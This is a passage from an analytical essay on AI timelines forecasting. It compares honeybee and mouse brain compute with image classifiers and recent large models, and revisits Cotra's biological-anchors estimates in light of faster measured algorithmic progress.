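With the direct count, the gap between bee and model falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 20. The figure of five seconds per decision is also doubtful. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) filmed honeybees choosing between colored disks. According to Macquarie University's *Bees make decisions better and faster than we do*, the bees took 0.6 seconds on average when they were confident and 1.4 seconds when they were not. Matching photographs presumably takes longer than telling colors apart, but if it took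 1.4 seconds, the gap would be a factor of about 5.

Counting only a third of the brain may instead underestimate the bee's total. MaBouDi and colleagues describe even a simple choice about a flower as "a whole-brain activity", and a bee's visual signals pass through the optic lobes before they reach the mushroom bodies. Counting the whole brain triples the total.

A different model might also have suited the comparison better. Shor wanted one that performed about as well as a bee, so that only the computation would differ, but Lee and colleagues' network performed much better. Their results table includes a much smaller, four-layer network that scored 55.5% on the same test, almost exactly the bees' converted score. By direct count, this network needs about 3×10⁷ FLOP per image, so Shor's figure is nearly right for a model that performs as well as bees, though not for the one Shor chose.

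| Model and assumptions about the bee | Bee, FLOP per image | Model, FLOP per image | Bee ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's estimate | 2×10¹⁰ | 2×10⁷ | 1,000 |
| Lee's network, counted directly | 2×10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 20 |
| Lee's network, bee takes 1.4 seconds | 6×10⁹ | 10⁹ | 5 |
| Lee's network, whole bee brain for 1.4 seconds | 2×10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 17 |
| Four-layer network | 2×10¹⁰ | 3×10⁷ | 700 |
| Four-layer network, bee takes 1.4 seconds | 6×10⁹ | 3×10⁷ | 200 |

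The bee brain's compute is also uncertain. Carlsmith's ranges could raise or lower every ratio in the table by a factor of 60 to 80.

Size also explains only part of a model's score. On a similar test with larger images, Lee and colleagues' network scored 51%, slightly less than a four-layer network, when trained without the techniques that stop a network from memorizing its training images. With those techniques and some extra training data, it scored 64%. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) reports that a network of the same size later scored 75.5% on the CIFAR-FS test. The amount of computation a network needs to match a bee therefore depends on how well people knew how to train networks at the time.

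### What it did to the forecast

Shor applied the thousandfold gap to Cotra's model in what the study calls a very naive way. If models need a thousandth of the computation that bees do, perhaps a transformative model needs a thousandth of what a person does. Dividing Carlsmith's range for the human brain by 1,000 gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The middle of that range is 10,000 times smaller than Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶, rather than 1,000 times, because she had assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain. With everything else unchanged, the median year for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035.

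Shor advised against believing this and suggested 2045 instead. That caution was sensible, partly because Cotra's factor of ten was a compromise between several kinds of evidence, which the naive calculation replaces with one task. Even if bees and models had come out equal, the same procedure would have removed her factor of ten and moved the median about five years earlier, to roughly 2045.

Shor also took the result as mild support for using biological anchors at all, since a gap of three orders of magnitude is not much larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates. That is a lenient standard, but the comparison could have failed it. If the gap had been anywhere near the one between people and desktop computers at addition, brain size would have been useless as a guide to model size.

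### One skill against a whole animal

A bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate, find food and get home, while Lee and colleagues built their model only to classify images. Shor thought this was probably the largest bias against bees in the comparison, and did not know how to correct for it.

In a comment on Shor's post, Rohin Shah wrote that bees presumably use their eyesight to detect movement and judge depth as well as to recognize things, and can probably cope with a wider variety of images. He added that a bee may know the right answer but fly elsewhere because it wants something else, so a bee that can classify 90% of pictures correctly might choose the right tube only 60% of the time. Another reader recalled that bees were narrow and bad at abstract shapes. Shor replied that bees are good at abstract shapes, as the symmetry experiment suggests, which supports Shah's point about variety.

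Shah guessed that these considerations should change the result by a factor of roughly 50, so a transformative model would need 20 times less computation than a human brain, instead of 1,000 times less. He guessed that this would still bring the forecast forward, to about 2045.

Carlsmith's work on human vision gives some support to the factor of 50. He faced the same problem when he compared image classifiers with the human visual cortex, and guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of it to classify images. If the same share holds for a bee's mushroom bodies, Shor's figure for the bee is too high by a factor of between 10 and about 330, and 50 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* gives another reason to think the share is small. Its two models, based on recordings from bee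 neurons and the anatomy of the mushroom bodies, used simple feature detectors to generalize across visual patterns without being tuned to any particular task.

Shah applied his discount to the original factor of 1,000. If it is applied to the direct counts instead, the four-layer network uses 4 to 14 times less computation than a bee, and Lee and colleagues' network is slightly behind the bee. Both results are close to the rough parity that Cotra had assumed from impressions alone. They depend on a guess about how much of the brain is at work, but that guess is better than assuming that every neuron in the mushroom bodies was involved in comparing flowers.

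Shah expected specialization to give a transformative model some advantage over a person, but a much smaller one than the classifier has over a bee, because transformative work may require a broad understanding of the world. Cotra had already allowed about one order of magnitude for skills that a transformative model wouldn't need, so a forecaster who adds the classifier's whole advantage would count some of it twice.

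One reader argued that evolution would probably have found a way to do this task with less computation if a bee's survival had depended on nothing else. But the classifier also used more computation than it needed to. Another reader noted that engineers can often cut a network's computation by an order of magnitude, with little loss of accuracy, by storing its numbers less precisely or skipping those close to zero.

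Bees have a clearer advantage in needing less training. Zhang's bees practiced on four pictures over about 80 rewarded visits, while the best version of Lee and colleagues' model practiced on about 21,000 tasks drawn from 48,000 images. Inherited knowledge may account for part of the difference, as Shor pointed out, but the bees also went from matching identical pictures to matching categories without being taught to. Shor thought a bee's learning during its life is more like GPT-3 picking up a task from examples in its prompt than like training a network. On that view, a fairer comparison would have been with a general model that had never practiced this kind of test.

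Another objection was that Shor had compared the computation needed to run a brain and a model, when most of the computation goes into training. Shah had asked a similar question about Cotra's report. Including training changes the comparison little in this case. Training that version of Lee and colleagues' network took about 4×10¹⁵ FLOP, assuming that training on an image takes three times as much computation as classifying one. A bee's brain would perform about 5×10¹⁶ FLOP in a life of six weeks. Neither figure includes the computation attributed to evolution, which no one can assign to a single skill.

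### The same idea with human vision

The author of *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* ran the comparison in the other direction. If software recognizes images as well as people do, its computing needs might reveal how much the corresponding part of the brain performs, and scaling up would give a figure for the whole brain. The post matched CoAtNet-7, an image classifier with 2.5 billion parameters, to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6×10¹² FLOP per image. The post assumed ten images a second and multiplied by the ratio of neurons in the whole brain to neurons in that area:

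2.6×10¹² × 10 × (86 billion / 280 million) ≈ 8×10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is eight times Carlsmith's central estimate and well within his range. But after collecting most of the data, the author realized that the software and the brain area perform different tasks. The classifier processes a still image of about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system takes input from about 120 million light-sensitive rods, assembles a scene from blurred fragments as the eyes jump around, and tracks motion. Software did not come close to people on most of this, so the computation it used could not serve as an estimate of the computation human vision requires.

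The choice of brain area creates an error in the opposite direction, because people recognize objects with several visual areas and the author counted only one. Including the others would match the same classifier to more neurons and lower the total for the brain. The author also considered hearing, but the numbers were harder to find, and speech recognition systems were still worse than people at following one voice in a crowded room.

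## Whether models perform like animals of the same size

By Karnofsky's rule, if a model outperforms an animal whose brain is the same size as the model, that is a sign that Cotra overestimated how large a transformative model must be. In 2020 nobody could apply the rule to a mouse, because even GPT-3 had fewer parameters than a mouse has synapses. Newer models have more, and some developers publish their models' parameter counts.

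### A model the size of three mice

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its model card, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one parameter per synapse, that matches the synapses in 2.8 mouse brains. But the model uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, so the newer model takes less computation per token.

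| Measure | GPT-3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters or synapses | 1.75×10¹¹ | 2.8×10¹² | 10¹² |
| Parameters used per token | 1.75×10¹¹ | 1.04×10¹¹ | |
| FLOP/s at ten tokens a second | 3.5×10¹² | 2.1×10¹² | 3.7×10¹² |

The leading closed models may be of similar size. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token. Nesov assumed this was an eighth of the total, which would be about 3.6 trillion.

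K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to the Kimi announcement of October 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model can finish realistic jobs by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. In early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models based on real users' sessions.

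Mice can't take these tests, so the useful comparison is with people. K3.1 Pro has about 3% as many parameters as a human brain has synapses, even using the low estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses, and it can do many jobs that people train for years to do. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was a hundred times as many parameters as K3.1 Pro has. She also assumed that running the model would take 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, while K3.1 Pro needs about 10¹² for the four or five tokens that make up that second. K3.1 Pro is not transformative, so it doesn't refute her estimate, but by Karnofsky's rule the estimate now looks too high for work that people do on computers.

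### One large brain or many small ones

K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers consist of separate modules, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. People who rank models against animals disagree about whether to count such a model as many small brains joined together or as one large brain. The case for many small brains is that a single token passes through only a twenty-seventh of the parameters. The case for one large brain is that the experts learn together and share the layers that relate words to one another. The router also picks different experts for different tokens, so a long answer can draw on most of them.

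The case for many small brains is weak because real brains are also mostly inactive at any moment. At the low firing rates Carlsmith assumed, most of a mouse's synapses carry no signal at a given moment, but they still count toward the total. Comparing K3.1 Pro's active parameters with all of a mouse's synapses would make the model a tenth the size of a mouse brain, but only because that comparison leaves out the model's inactive parameters while including the mouse's inactive synapses.

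It makes more sense to match total parameters with synapses, since both store what the system has learned, and to use active parameters only to estimate running compute. Carlsmith's formula for brain compute already accounts for inactive synapses through the firing rate. By these measures, K3.1 Pro has about as much storage as three mouse brains and, at ten tokens a second, uses a little over half the compute of one. Dividing it into smaller brains would give 27 pieces, each a tenth the size of a mouse brain, and none would work alone.

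### Where bees and mice are still ahead

In a movement experiment from the same Kimi announcement, K3.1 Pro built a walking simulator from an open-source model of the human body with 402 muscle components, then wrote and refined a program to control it. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds. After 167 rounds of work and 420 reviews, it walked for 11.2 seconds.

This is impressive engineering, and a two-legged body with hundreds of muscles is harder to balance than a mouse's. But K3.1 Pro wrote software to control the body in a simulation rather than controlling it directly, and the body did for only eleven seconds what animals do all day on rough ground. A bee flies, navigates and lands with about one synapse for every 3,000 of K3.1 Pro's parameters. The experiment can't show whether a network of this size is incapable of controlling a body well or just hasn't been trained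 to.

Animals also need far less experience than models do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the text used to train the largest models at hundreds of trillions of tokens. A mouse that lives two years has about 63 million seconds to learn, so such a model reads several million tokens for each second of the mouse's life. This exaggerates the difference, because a second of sight, smell and touch contains much more information than one token, and the mouse starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. A trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but only after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

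### Why size and ability come apart

Artificial networks might get more out of each parameter than brains get out of each synapse. How much they get has certainly changed over time. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public data and public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. A fixed exchange rate between parameters and synapses therefore can't be right. But an advantage per parameter should help with every kind of task, and so far it has mostly shown up in tasks on a computer.

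That unevenness is easier to explain if language is a small part of what a brain does, because language models would then have the same advantage of specialization that Shor's classifier had over a bee. This would also explain why K3.1 Pro comes close to people on some tasks, if those tasks use only about 3% of a human brain. That might be enough for producing grammatical sentences, but it seems less likely to be enough for programming, which also takes planning, memory and an idea of what the user wants. So specialization probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

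The other candidate is training. A mouse's brain performs about 4×10¹² FLOP/s, so over two years:

4×10¹² × 6.3×10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.5×10²⁰ FLOP

GPT-3's training took about 3×10²³ FLOP, as much computation as a mouse brain does in 1,200 lifetimes. A human brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much in nine or ten years. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

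| | Total FLOP | Mouse lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee, six weeks | 5×10¹⁶ | 0.0002 |
| Mouse, two years | 2.5×10²⁰ | 1 |
| GPT-3, training | 3×10²³ | 1,200 |
| Human, 18 years | 6×10²³ | 2,300 |
| Claude model at Kaplan's ceiling, training | 10²⁶ | 400,000 |

GPT-3 ranks above the mouse even on the high estimate for the mouse, which leaves it 24 lifetimes ahead. Its position near a human child is uncertain, because across Carlsmith's full range for the human brain, GPT-3's training corresponds to anything from five weeks to 950 years of human life. Still, "about half an upbringing" describes how GPT-3 wrote better than "a fifth of a mouse" does.

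Training also fits what has changed since then. If Nesov's guess is right, Claude Opus 4 uses less than three times as many parameters per token as GPT-3, while a model near Kaplan's ceiling uses over 300 times as much training compute as GPT-3. K3.1 Pro is another example. Moonshot made it by giving an existing model, K3, much more reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and changing some of its layers. The margin over the average model on Agent Arena rose from 0.9% for K3 to 5.1% for K3.1 Pro.

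Training compute does not reliably rank models by capability either. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about 170 times the compute of a human upbringing, but would still need a person to check its work. The kind of training also matters. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared models by their scores on a capability index and by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

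### Whether a brain can date a program

In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected using brain comparisons to forecast AI at all. He argued that brains and programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs doesn't help predict when a comparable program will arrive. In his view, even if Moravec had the biology exactly right, he had no grounds for assuming that a given amount of compute would yield a given amount of intelligence. Yudkowsky expected the first human-level system to use a method that Cotra's quantities did not describe.

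Karnofsky replied that the report estimated when developers could afford one very expensive route to transformative AI. By then, somebody would probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper bound on the date.

Yudkowsky also replied that using far more compute might not work at all. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 methods, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Nobody has run that experiment, because developers changed both the designs and the training, but deep learning did not stall near GPT-3's level. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened, and that AI had mostly improved along the measurable lines Cotra assumed.

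The bound has therefore held up better than the objection to it, though it is less useful as an estimate of the date. Cotra weighed reasons her figure might be too late against reasons it might be too early and offered it as a rough central estimate, so readers who took 2050 as her best guess understood her correctly.

In December 2025 Yudkowsky returned to the matter and asked publicly whether anyone at Open Philanthropy who expected AI sooner had ever controlled much of its funding. The replies soon turned to Cotra's method. One forecaster said he had changed the inputs in her spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, people are starting with an intuition and looking for inputs to fit it. The forecaster said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed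 that they still played a central role.

Another participant compared Cotra's report with a forecast by a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. The report had projected a $1 billion training run for 2025, while in 2022 the panel expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Her method predicted spending much better than theirs. The exchange about the spreadsheet is still a fair criticism of the report's final date, which can move by 20 years even if the assumed size of a brain stays the same.

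### Why the date was late

Alexander traced most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's measurements, which Alexander took from a 2025 review by John Crox, put the figure at about 200%, or a factor of three. Combined with growth in computing power, this made effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) grow 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected a factor of about 3.6, as had Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

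Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years because she expected researchers to improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task. But matching AlexNet had become easy, and later work found much faster progress on harder tasks. Her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, because 16 months was already twice the halving time implied by a threefold improvement per year.

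The 200% figure is a rough estimate. Patel and Han's 44-fold gain over six years works out to about 90% a year, in models far smaller than the leading ones. The rate may depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations do little in small training runs and help more as runs grow. Patel and Han expected better data to help less as models grow, because a large model can learn from text that would be wasted on a small one. Both 90% and 200% are far above 30%.

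In a published reply to Alexander, one critic argued that this diagnosis was wrong and that much of the recent speed-up came from letting models work at length on a problem before answering. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. This shift changed the relationship between compute and ability that Cotra's forecast relied on, which is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had warned about. The critic also rejected Alexander's point that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly canceled out, because averaging guesses removes noise but can't help if the process that produced them has no connection to the truth.

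Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o3 also shows a large gain with almost no change in pretraining. Alexander had considered the effect of reasoning models and thought it too small to explain a 20-year miss. That seems right, because progress was already much faster than 30% a year before reasoning models existed. A commenter on the reply added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. The reply is right, though, that "algorithmic progress" is now used for every gain that doesn't come from more compute, including some that Cotra never tried to model.

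Kaplan's ceiling makes it possible to redo her forecast from 2026. Six years of threefold gains cut her training requirements by a factor of about 730. The last column shows how long it would take to get from 10²⁶ FLOP to what remains, if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year:

| Scenario | Requirement in 2020 | Requirement in 2026 | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 1.4×10²⁸ FLOP | 2 |
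| Medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ FLOP | 4×10³¹ FLOP | 5 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 1.4×10³⁵ FLOP | 9 |

The starting point could be too low because, as Nesov noted, "most" Claude models may not include the largest. Budgets may also stop growing so fast. But at anything like this pace, the brain comparison hardly affects the date. A tenfold error in model size now takes less than two years to make up, compared with five to seven at Cotra's rates. So the late forecast is no evidence that she got the size of a transformative model wrong, and an accurate corrected forecast would be little evidence for her estimate.

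Fast algorithmic progress does more to weaken the claim that equal size means equal ability. Under Cotra's rule, training compute rises with model size to the power of 1.8. If developers had used the whole 730-fold saving in compute to make models smaller, a model in 2026 could match one from 2020 with about a fortieth of the parameters. With Patel and Han's 44-fold saving, it would need about an eighth. Even if a model with 10¹² parameters had been exactly as capable as a mouse in 2020, a model of the same size in 2026 would be more capable than a mouse.
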